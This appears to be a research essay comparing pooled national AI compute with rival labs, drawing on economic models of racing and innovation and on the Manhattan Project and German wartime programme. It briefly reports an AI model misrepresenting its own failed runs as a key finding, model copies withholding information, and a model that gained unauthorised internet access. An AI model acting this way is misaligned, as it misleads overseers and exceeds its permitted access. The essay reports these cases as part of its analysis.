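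A normal distribution may understate the value of rare breakthroughs. Suppose one approach in ten makes research ten times as fast and the others make no difference. Four projects with independent ideas have a 34% chance that at least one finds a fast approach, compared with 10% for one pooled project. But at an elasticity of 0.65 and with no sharing, the best of the four has an average speed of about 1.7, compared with 1.9 for the pooled project. The best of the four is slower on average because each has only a quarter of the chips.

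A pooled project can also test approaches before committing to one. It could give four teams a quarter of the chips each for a month, then put all the chips behind the most promising approach. At an elasticity of 0.65, the trial would reduce the year's progress by about 5%. The trial works only if a month is long enough to tell the approaches apart. As with the earlier replication argument, separate projects have an advantage in exploration only if their ideas differ more than those of teams in one organisation. Suppose rivals' results have a correlation of 0.2 and internal teams' results 0.8. Variety then raises the rivals' expected best result by $0.46\sigma$ more than the internal teams'. If the rivals share nothing with each other, this makes up for their smaller shares of the chips only if a good approach is at least about seven times as fast as an average one.

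### How different are rival labs?

Rival AI projects start with much the same ideas. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, though less so in applied fields, where laboratories share less. AI labs hire from the same universities and from one another, and read the same papers.

Competition can also push separate projects towards the same approach. Suppose two equally good labs are racing for a prize. Approach A has a 50% chance of working and approach B, independently, has a 30% chance. Labs that choose the same approach succeed or fail together, and if both labs succeed, each is equally likely to finish first. If both choose A, each has a 25% chance of winning. A lab that switched to B would have only a 22.5% chance, so both stay with A, and the nation has a 50% chance of success. With one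 lab on each approach, it would have a 65% chance. A single project with two teams would have no reason to put both on A.

The labs do spread out when the second approach is good enough. In this example, one of the two labs would switch to B if B's chance of working were above one in three. If four labs all started on A, one would switch if B's chance were above one in five, because each lab gains less from an approach when more labs pursue it. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* similarly concludes that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but that competing firms may duplicate too much.

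The record of AI labs fits this picture fairly well. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Amodei thinks frontier companies regularly find the same efficiency gains. Their overall results are also close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon ties with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, just behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But labs with quite different methods could reach similar scores, so these scores are weak evidence about how alike their ideas are.

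Scores in particular fields differ modestly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics scale but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These gaps might come from different research ideas, or just from different decisions about which skills to train.

OpenAI's bet on scaling up existing methods is probably the best example of an unpopular bet that proved valuable. Levin and Maas (2020) noted in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that OpenAI was the lab most closely associated with the idea that making existing methods much larger might be enough to reach human-level AI. They thought it more likely that the field still needed basic research, and they took the fairly small investments by technology companies and governments as a sign that most experts and funders agreed.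 A national project that followed the prevailing view in 2020 might have put most of its money into other approaches.

But the bet didn't need a large share of anyone's compute at first. Levin and Maas cite an estimate that the compute to train GPT-3 cost $12 million, which a national project could easily have given to one team. It is less clear that a sceptical director would have done so. If each of four directors independently has a 20% chance of backing an unpopular idea, the chance that at least one backs it is 59%. Separate ownership helps here because nobody can veto an idea for the whole country. A pooled project could copy this by giving several people their own research budgets, but it would have to keep its promise not to interfere with those budgets.

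How much such freedom helps depends on the state of the field. Levin and Maas use a problem's "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them all at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs, and extra money doesn't help much. Once researchers have identified the sub-problems, large sums can speed up progress a great deal. Independent projects therefore seem most useful before that point, and pooled compute after it. AI research is at both stages at once, because researchers know the sub-problems in improving an existing training method but not those in finding its successor.

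### Small teams in human science

People often cite evidence from human science in favour of small groups. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that smaller teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. Their index treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, and as developing existing ideas if later papers cite both.

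The index has drawn considerable criticism. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that it falls as reference lists get longer, because a later paper with more references is more likely to cite both a paper and the earlier work that paper cites. In their analysis, the negative relationship between the index and team size was very small, and it turned positive for papers with eight or more authors.

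Even if the original finding is right, it is about the size of teams, not the number of organisations that employ them. A project with a nation's chips could be made up of hundreds of small teams. It would lose the benefit of small teams only if its managers merged them into large ones, which may be tempting when everyone works on a single frontier model.

### An Einstein and a Bohr

Once AI research is automated, the variety of a project's ideas could depend less on its people and more on its models. Trammell regards the similarity of today's automated researchers as a severe limitation. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, the copies would tend to share the same biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

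Under the best-of-$n$ formula, $c_n$ is 2.51 for a hundred researchers and 0.56 for two, so a hundred copies do no better than two independent researchers of the same ability if the correlation between the copies' results is about 0.95. At a correlation of 0.8, the hundred copies gain $1.12\sigma$ from choosing the best result, twice as much as the independent pair. A large number of copies can therefore make up for a lot of similarity if they differ even moderately. However, the formula covers only the single best result and leaves out what Einstein and Bohr gained from arguing with each other.

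To compare one developer's model with several, suppose again that copies of one model have a correlation of 0.8. A hundred copies of one model would gain $1.12\sigma$. Four different models with 25 copies each would gain about $1.7\sigma$ if the correlation between models were 0.2, but only about $1.3\sigma$ if it were 0.7. These figures assume that all the models are equally capable, but four projects with a quarter of the chips each would have weaker models than a pooled project.

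Research on model errors suggests that different developers' models are fairly similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Wrong answers to test questions are very different from research ideas, and the study covers models that are now old. But if the same pattern holds for ideas, four rival AI workforces would add less variety than four rival human ones.

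The reviewer in *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* did find useful differences between two models, apparently Fable 5.1 and Astra. He asked both the same hard question, got very good answers that complemented each other, and planned to ask both from then on. One question is weak evidence, and a pooled project could get the same benefit by keeping more than one kind of model.

A pooled project could train several different models instead of one. If four projects each spend about 10% of their compute on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024 by You's estimate, a pooled project could train four different models of the same size for 10% of the national total. It would then give up its larger frontier run and some of the better judgement that a larger model brings. Trammell expects a solution that takes less compute. Developers can change neural networks much more easily than anyone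 can change a brain, so he thinks fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and continual learning should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. If that works, a project could develop AI researchers with very different ways of thinking from the same base model.

### Getting copies out of a rut

Copies of one model differ more than you would expect from their identical weights. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at quite different scores, and considerable extra compute did not close the gaps. Each run seemed to stay within one region of possible solutions, which the paper calls an idea basin.

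The remedy was to stop the agent periodically and split it into several parallel copies. Each copy received the files produced so far but started with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continued from whichever copy had the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this method scored 44.4% higher than running separate agents throughout and taking the best one at the end, using the same total compute.

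This somewhat supports the idea that a pooled project would gain by regularly moving all its teams onto the best solution so far, which secretive rivals can't do. But these tasks came with a score, so choosing the best copy was easy.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) reports a similar problem in teams of communicating agents. As its history grew, each agent stuck more closely to its past attempts and made fewer and smaller changes. Discarding the agents' sessions and the record of earlier candidates, then restarting from the best candidate so far, improved results by up to 15% over parallel agents. A shared record prevents duplication but can also narrow a team's ideas, so even a pooled project with perfect internal communication might benefit from keeping some teams unaware of the others' work.

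Agents also tend to choose the same projects. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes earlier research in which a short set of instructions stopped AI agents from duplicating one another's projects. Fantl then wrote an open letter containing such a procedure and tested about 50 versions on some 5,300 research agents, which used six Claude and GPT models, to find wording that made agents more likely to follow it. A project can give the instructions to its own agents. Rivals' agents could follow the same procedure, but companies may have to reveal what they are working on to avoid duplicating one another's projects.

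### Choosing which ideas to drop

Many ideas are of limited use to a project that can't tell which ones are good. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that AI models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A project that dropped approaches because of such results would sometimes drop the best one.

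Newer models had related weaknesses in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If one model both proposes and judges the approaches, that preference would favour those most familiar to it, and every team in a pooled project would share the bias.

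Four projects with four different models might make different mistakes, so one might pursue a good idea that another rejects. A pooled project could get some of this protection by having people or several kinds of model judge proposals. Models' judgements of novelty seem especially unreliable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to the test setup led to very different verdicts. Measurements of how varied AI-generated ideas are may also be unreliable if another AI model does the judging.

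AI systems have also had trouble producing new ideas that work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the agents achieved at best 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test compared them against only one technique, so the figure might differ for others.

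Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If the same is true of AI research, people would still choose the research directions under partial automation, and the number of people choosing independently would matter as much as it does now. It might matter more, because each choice would direct far more work.

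This stage may be short. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Once models also choose the directions, four projects in one nation would pursue different ones only to the extent that their models differ. Distillation would make the models more alike, since a model trained on a rival's outputs probably learns to approach problems in some of the same ways. Secrecy would have the opposite effect, because labs that no longer exchanged staff or papers would have fewer ideas in common, though they would also be less able to use each other's findings.

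## Does rivalry make projects faster?

The comparisons so far treat four rival projects as smaller copies of one pooled project. But rivalry could change how much of its compute a project puts into making its models more capable, how well its managers run it, and how much investors spend on chips. We discuss investment last because it would change the nation's total compute, which the comparisons so far assume is the same either way.

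A project that pools the compute of four equal rivals has four times the chips of any one of them. If the rivals would have shared nothing, the pooled project can match the leader's compute for capability research by devoting a quarter as large a fraction of its chips to it. For example, if each rival devotes 80%, the pooled project needs 20% to keep up. If the leader can use half of its rivals' research effort, the pooled project needs 50% at the same 80%. These figures hold at any compute elasticity.

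### Would a monopolist try as hard?

The classic reason to expect less innovation from a monopolist is the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose an invention would earn its owner $100 million a year. An outsider who earns nothing today would gain all of it. A monopolist who already earns $60 million a year from the old product would gain only $40 million, because the invention would replace its existing profits.

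Joseph Schumpeter had argued the opposite in 1943. He said competition erodes the profits from an invention, which leaves firms with less reason to fund research and less money to do it. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro 2012) quotes Arrow's partial concession that a monopolist might have the stronger incentive if it could capture more of an invention's value. Arrow added that the replacement effect, meaning the loss of profits the monopolist already earns, would still have to be subtracted from that incentive.

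Arrow's monopolist doesn't fear that anyone else will get the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that this fear can reverse Arrow's result. In the example, suppose an outsider with the invention would earn $50 million and leave the old firm with $20 million. The old firm would then gain $80 million by getting the invention first, compared with the outsider's $50 million. A national project is closer to Arrow's monopolist if it has no serious foreign competitor, and closer to Gilbert and Newbery's if it has a close one.

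Arrow was also writing about inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive when the invention is a new product, depending partly on whether the new product is better than the old one. AI labs both cut costs and sell better models, so neither result fits them exactly. A government project might not aim for profit, and its effort would then depend on what the politicians in charge wanted.

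In early patent-race models, each firm decides once how much to invest, and more investment brings the discovery sooner. In later models, firms watch each other's progress. A firm may then invest early to deter a rival, a follower may leapfrog the leader, or a follower may become discouraged (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Whether a rival spurs effort therefore depends partly on how close the rival is.

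Closeness between rivals is also central to the best-known evidence. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents. Innovation rose with competition until margins fell to about 5%, then declined, forming an upside-down U. To check that competition was the cause, they used changes that governments had imposed for other reasons, such as privatisations and the European single market.

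Their explanation is that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape competition, which has already cut the profits they would give up by innovating. Firms that are behind have less reason to innovate, because competition cuts the profit they would earn by catching up. In the model, a leader can be only one step ahead, because whenever it advances, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader that is already a step ahead therefore never innovates.

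The leading AI labs look a lot like the level firms, since their scores are close and copying usually takes months. A pooled project might instead be in the leader's position, with only distant foreign rivals. But real leads can be longer than one step, and the model doesn't include the speedup a leader gets in its own later work when it improves its AI researchers.

*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews several later tests, which had conflicting results. Hashmi found that competition reduced innovation in American data, while Beneito and colleagues found that it increased innovation in Spain. Correa found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterwards, and attributed the original curve to a mistake in the statistical model. Chinese imports seem to have increased patenting in 12 European countries and reduced it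 in the United States, perhaps because American markets were already more competitive. Griffith, who co-wrote the original study, and Van Reenen think the curve has held up reasonably well, and that competition increases innovation more often than it reduces it.

Studies of single industries are a closer comparison for a merger of AI labs. Goettler and Gordon simulated the market for computer processors without AMD, Intel's main competitor, and found that Intel would have innovated about 4% more. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to keep improving them to get customers to buy again. AI labs mostly charge for use, so this pressure is probably weaker for them. Igami and Uetake found that innovation in hard disks increased as the number of makers rose from one to two and from two to three, with no clear gain after that. If AI resembled hard disks, merging five labs into three would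 reduce innovation only slightly, and merging three into one would reduce it more.

However, the firms in these studies could choose how much to spend on research, so the studies are weak evidence on how fast a project would go with a fixed number of chips. They are better evidence on whether rivalry makes companies invest more, or move resources into research from other uses.

### Speed, safety and the research share

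AI labs can move faster by taking resources from safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety reduces the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, so total speed rises.

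According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, each firm responds to extra competitors by devoting a larger share of its resources to speed. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it, so one firm's caution benefits all of them, but only that firm gives up its chance of winning. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because staying out would give up the chance of winning without protecting them from a catastrophe.

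How a rise in total speed affects the date of the first AGI depends on returns to scale and on what the firms share. Suppose one firm would put 50% of the pool into speed, while four rivals with a quarter each would put in 80%. These shares are invented. The table gives the resulting speed of AI progress at an elasticity of 0.65. The first three rows use the formula for spillovers with field-wide diminishing returns.

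| How the four firms' work combines | Speed relative to the single firm |
|---|---|
| The leader uses only its own work | 55% |
| The leader can use half of its rivals' effort | 100% |
| The leader can use all of it | 136% |
| Each firm has an independent chance of one breakthrough | 220% |

Simple patent-race models resemble the last row. In them, discoveries arrive at random, so four firms' chances add up, and with diminishing returns four small efforts have a better combined chance than one large one. If returns are increasing, splitting lowers the combined chance unless the shift towards speed is large enough to compensate. But most AI progress accumulates, and four projects that are each a quarter of the way to a goal don't add up to one that has reached it. Total speed can therefore rise while the leading project slows down.

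Labs also have little safety compute to shift. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its AI research compute in July. If a lab moved all of that to capability research, the research would go only about 4% faster at an elasticity of 0.65. Racing could speed up a lab more by cutting delays than by moving compute, for example if the lab shortened the tests before a release or ignored security rules like those that restricted work on Astra in August.

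### What happens as labs join the race

Gan calculates how many chips labs would put into research as more of them compete. In his game, each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research. It spends 5% on safety and leaves the rest for customers. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys everyone's stake. Each lab therefore asks whether one more month's delay would reduce the danger by enough to be worth it. The reduction that would persuade it is

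$$N r + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the value of a head start in winning the prize, and $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with $N$ because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's baseline, the total is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

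The third column of the table gives his results for the takeoff, from automated coding to superhuman AI scientists. Each lab keeps its own compute as others join, so four labs have twice as many chips in total as two, and the results don't show the effect of splitting a fixed stock. For the last column, we used his arrival-time formula and research shares but held total compute fixed at the three labs' combined amount.

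| Labs | Compute put into capability research | Takeoff if each lab keeps its compute | Takeoff if a fixed total is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 25.0 months |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 16.1 months |
| 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 17.3 months |

The last column is only an illustration, because labs with different amounts of compute would probably choose different shares. In it, with up to four labs, harder racing more than makes up for the smaller projects. A fifth lab only makes each project smaller, because the share can't rise above 95% when the other 5% goes to safety.

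One project with all the chips could match the four labs by putting only 24% of them into research. If it put in 50%, it would finish in about 12.5 months. But a lone project in this game has no prize to lose, so it faces the same choice as labs that follow a common rule. Gan finds that such labs would put 0.06% of their compute into research and take 69 months. On these assumptions, the project's goals affect its speed far more than the concentration of compute does.

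These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, though. He borrows from the AI Futures Project a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which gives a lone project a very strong reason to wait. With 25%, the share under a common rule is still only 0.72%. The 50% share for three labs is also an assumption, because he sets the value of a head start to produce it, and the shares for two and four labs follow from it. If each new lab adds its own danger to the total, instead of sharing a fixed total with the others, the required reduction is slightly lower for four labs than for three (8.0% against 8.3%, by our calculation from his equations).

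The model also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff. Its labs limit their research only because it is dangerous, and the remaining compute goes to customers. Real labs serve customers because they need the money, and might do so even if they thought research was perfectly safe.

The case for splitting compute is strongest if rivals share every finding, but another of Gan's results is that this sharing would remove their reason to race. If all the labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added, so they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. A nation therefore can't count on getting the full benefit of both racing and labs using each other's findings. A delay in publishing would restore part of the incentive to race.

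Rivals don't always race, even when they keep secrets. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed. Both are in danger once AI gets ahead of safety measures. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can't restart once they have stopped, and find that competing firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. This result doesn't show whether competition makes firms faster, because every firm in the model moves at the same speed until it stops.

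### What a national project could do with its customers' chips

A national project could take chips away from customers, which a company with competitors can't do. If one company stopped selling its best model, its customers would go elsewhere and its investors might too. Forethought notes that a single project would have no incentive to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with competitors.

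How much research would speed up if a lab moved chips from customers to research depends on how many chips customers use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that 45% of a lab's compute serves customers and 50% goes to capability research. Moving all the customer compute to capability research would multiply research compute by 1.9 and, at an elasticity of 0.65, research speed by about 1.5. Downing estimates that Anthropic uses less than a third of its compute for customers, which implies that research would become at most 1.3 times as fast. Merging four equal projects would make research about 2.5 times as fast as in each project alone, so diverting customer compute would be a useful addition but not the main benefit.

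The project would then need another source of money for new chips. Suppose customers had used a third of its compute, and losing their revenue cut the growth of its compute from fourfold to threefold a year. It would start with 1.5 times the research compute it would otherwise have had, but after about 17 months that advantage would be gone, and from then on it would have less. Diverting chips therefore suits a short sprint, which automated research makes more plausible. Taxpayers could also replace the lost revenue.

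Pooling also doesn't remove all of the project's rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the United States and China as racing to deploy AI early and undervaluing the option to wait, because each fears being second. That fear would still drive an American national project.

But the fear might weaken as the project pulled further ahead of China, whose best models are probably already some months behind. Forethought points out that if pooling widened the lead, the United States could go more slowly later and still stay ahead. In Aghion and colleagues' terms, the race would become less level, unless China merged its own projects too.

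A director could also have teams inside the project compete. The US Navy does something like this when it buys research from small companies. Several firms write proposals, some of them build prototypes, and at most one gets the production contract. In a study that Griffith and Van Reenen describe, Bhattacharya calculates that admitting more firms to the prototype stage would lead to better innovations. He argues that the Navy doesn't do so because it cares more about containing costs. The director of a national AI project could be tempted to cut a second team for the same reason.

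### Who notices if the project is badly run?

The economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Owners can't see everything their managers do, so managers can get away with poor work as long as the company survives. Competition makes that harder because a badly run firm loses customers to better-run firms and may go bankrupt. Griffith and Van Reenen report that, on average, studies find competition improves both management and productivity.

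A national project could not easily go bankrupt, and no domestic rival could replace it. Ministers might appoint its leaders for their loyalty, or divide its work among regions whose votes they needed. It would also be hard to tell whether slow progress was due to a difficult problem or bad management. Today, if one lab takes a year to do what another did in six months, its board can at least ask why. A foreign project would provide some comparison, but it would have different chips and keep more secrets.

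Having several projects also gives a nation more than one chance of good management. The earlier calculation for the best of four approaches applies to managers too, as long as their quality varies independently between projects. If four equal projects share nothing, the best management makes up for their smaller shares of the chips only if managers one standard deviation better than average make a project at least 2.4 times as fast. If the leader can use half of its rivals' effort, 1.35 times is enough. An effect of that size seems quite possible to us, because so many decisions about hiring, code, experiments and promotions affect the speed of research.

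A government could avoid this loss at first by putting the best of the four management teams in charge, but it would have more trouble knowing when to replace that team.

Separate projects also protect a nation against interruptions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes how it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause did not apply to OpenAI's rivals. If the leading lab pauses for 11 days and the runner-up is three days behind, the country's best AI stops improving for only about three days, whereas a pause in a pooled project would stop progress for all 11.

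Pauses of that length barely change the overall comparison, since 11 days is 3% of a year. Even if a leader with a quarter of the chips could use half of its rivals' effort, a pooled project would have to stand idle for more than three months a year to lose its advantage. A long investigation, a strike, a court order or a budget dispute in the legislature could cause that. But a serious accident at one company might lead the government to halt all of them, and splitting the chips among companies would then offer no protection.

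### If rivalry brings in more money

We can't assume equal totals when asking how many chips the nation would buy under each arrangement. Rivalry may attract investment because several groups of investors each hope to back the winner. Firms in patent races can even spend more in total than is good for the industry, since part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. That excess spending may still make projects faster, even though it is wasteful for the industry.

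How much extra money rivalry would have to attract again depends on spillovers. If the leader has a quarter of the nation's chips and can use half of its rivals' effort, splitting requires 1.6 times as much total compute to match a pooled project. If the leader can use none of that effort, splitting requires four times as much. If rival companies' total compute grew fourfold a year and a national project's grew 2.5-fold, starting from equal amounts, the companies would have 1.6 times as much as the project after one year and four times as much after about three. These growth rates are invented, but they show why the answer could depend on how far ahead one looks.

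Schumpeter's argument applies here too. If customers can easily switch between labs, prices fall, and investors may stop paying for research that earns so little. Fewer labs with higher profit margins might then buy more chips in total. There is some evidence from other industries that competition can either increase or reduce innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one study in which innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly. They also cite a study in which companies that illegally fixed prices innovated more while their cartels lasted than after prosecutors ended them, apparently because the companies had more money for research.

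AI labs have raised enormous sums while competing hard. This is weak evidence that rivalry attracted the money, since investors might have paid as much or more for a share in a monopoly. A national project's funding would depend on a legislature, which could spend more than any investor in an emergency but might lose interest after an election.

### Which pressures survive automation?

Some of the inefficiency of a large organisation without rivals comes from its staff, who may work less hard when their employer can't fail, or guard information to protect their careers. Automated researchers don't need the threat of bankruptcy to keep working, although even copies of the same model sometimes withhold information from one another. If automated researchers replace most of the staff, rivalry will matter less as a source of motivation.

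Rivalry would still affect the people who set goals and budgets, and the delays they cause would take up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a project with a quarter of the chips needs 90 days of research to reach a milestone and spends another 10 waiting for human decisions. A pooled project does the same research in 37 days but waits 20 days for decisions because of its bureaucracy. It finishes in 57 days, while the small project takes 100. If all research became ten times faster but human decisions took just as long, the small project would finish in 19 days and the pooled one in about 24.

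The pooled project loses its lead in this example even though its bureaucracy has not changed. Raising the compute elasticity to 0.90 would not restore its lead, because it would still need about 23 days. If its managers decided as quickly as the small project's, it would stay ahead, but automation would reduce its speed from 2.1 times the small project's to 1.4 times. These estimates are based on the assumption that automated research needs as many human decisions as before. If people delegated most of those decisions to AI systems, the delays would shrink in both kinds of project. A government would probably be slower to delegate than a company that was afraid of losing.

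The incentive to put chips into research may not weaken as AI research is automated. In Gan's game, a shorter takeoff makes the labs race harder if a head start is worth as much per month as before. Secrecy would also strengthen the incentive. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Labs would be hiding new capabilities in this way if they kept their strongest models for their own research.

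Hidden models would also make it harder to judge how well a project is run by comparing it with rivals. A board can compare its lab with competitors only through what they release, and faster research would make those products out of date sooner, as it would leaked findings. Once the board learned that its lab was badly managed, it could have little time left to fix the problem.

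## What do past national projects show?

Governments have often had to decide whether one project should control a scarce resource, though nobody has yet pooled a nation's AI chips. For each case below, we ask who controlled the resource, how many approaches ran in parallel, how much work the teams duplicated, and what else could explain the result.

### Four routes to an atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the programme that people most often compare with AI. It grew out of separate research efforts. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history, university laboratories did most of the early work, largely with money from private foundations. The government's first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000.

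The scarcest resource was material for the bomb itself. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is of the right type, uranium-235, and chemical methods can't separate it from the rest. By May 1942 researchers were considering four ways to produce bomb material. Three enriched uranium, meaning they raised its share of uranium-235. Gaseous diffusion forced a uranium gas through a porous barrier, centrifuges spun the gas, and electromagnetic separation bent beams of charged atoms with magnets. The fourth used a reactor to make plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. The committee in charge couldn't tell which would work best, so it recommended taking all four towards full production as fast as possible.

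In September the Army put Leslie Groves in command of the project. Within two days he moved to buy a Tennessee site that his predecessor had put off buying, and obtained a higher priority for materials. Two months later his committee cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and chose to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first. The project's scientific committee had considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, but James Conant, a chemist who helped run the programme, persuaded it not to.

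It would have been risky for the Manhattan Project to rely on a single way of enriching uranium. British scientists had recommended gaseous diffusion alone in 1941, but by mid-1944 nobody could make a good enough barrier and even the British had given up on it. The first electromagnetic units broke down in late 1943, and their output was disappointing once they ran. Groves therefore linked the methods, feeding one plant's slightly enriched uranium into the next. In Nelson's analysis of parallel prototypes, the planner keeps the best one and drops the rest, but Groves gained by combining methods that were each too weak alone. Separate owners would have found this harder to arrange.

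One of those methods survived only because someone outside the project kept working on it. Thermal diffusion separates uranium in tall pipes with a hot wall and a cold one. The government's uranium committee rejected it in 1940, and later reviewers didn't give it a main role either. Philip Abelson carried on with support from the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme. Groves was not up to date on this work until Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, about 21 times as many as Abelson's, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. The central project had the money and steam to use the method on that scale. But keeping the Navy's work separate probably delayed the plant, since Groves might have built it sooner if he had followed Abelson's progress.

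The project deliberately duplicated a good deal of work. Chemists pursued four ways of extracting plutonium, and engineers in Chicago and at the chemical company DuPont backed different ways of cooling the reactors. Gosling writes that competition between laboratories added to the sense of urgency, so some rivalry survived under central command. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the original estimate, which covered spending only to 1944, at about $148 million.

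### Germany's divided uranium

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany organised research on it as soon as the war began. Koeth and Hiebert (2019), in *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, contrast the Manhattan Project's central leadership with Germany's programme, in which three groups each ran a separate series of reactor experiments.

Germany's divided uranium stock in World War II is probably the closest historical parallel to split compute. Reed (2019) calculates in *A note on German uranium stores* that all 1,064 German uranium cubes would have weighed about 2.5 tons. The first American reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, used about 5.6 tons of uranium metal and a much larger amount of uranium oxide. Even if the Germans had pooled every cube, they would have had less than half as much metal as Fermi. But they slowed the neutrons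 with heavy water, which works better than Fermi's graphite, so their reactor needed less uranium. Pooling might therefore have given them a working reactor, but they would still have been a long way from a bomb.

The division may have reflected the project's low priority as much as it caused the project's failure. According to the Deutsches Museum, only a few dozen scientists worked on uranium in the first two years of the war, when Germany did not seem to need powerful new weapons. In late 1941 Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, concluded that the research could not affect the war's outcome and handed it to a civilian agency. The work had some central administration before then. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, names Kurt Diebner, an Army Ordnance official, as the group's most important administrator. According to StrategyPage's review of the book, Germany never had the industrial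 capacity to make enough bomb material, however well it organised its physicists.

Germany also spent far less than the United States, about a thousandth as much by a common estimate. To compare the effect of this gap with that of the division into groups, we can borrow the elasticity of 0.65 from AI research. A thousandfold difference in resources would then make one project about 90 times as fast as the other, while dividing a project into three equal groups that share nothing would make it about half as fast. The right elasticity for wartime physics could be very different, but at any positive value the budget matters more than the division.

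### Apollo and its Soviet rivals

NASA's Apollo programme first landed people on the Moon in July 1969. It cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, including $6.4 billion for the Saturn V rockets, according to the Congressional Research Service. NASA compared its three main approaches largely on paper: sending one enormous rocket directly to the surface, assembling a ship in Earth orbit, or leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, campaigned for the lander against sceptical colleagues, and NASA chose it in July 1962. It then built one kind of Moon rocket and one kind of lander, so it duplicated few whole systems.

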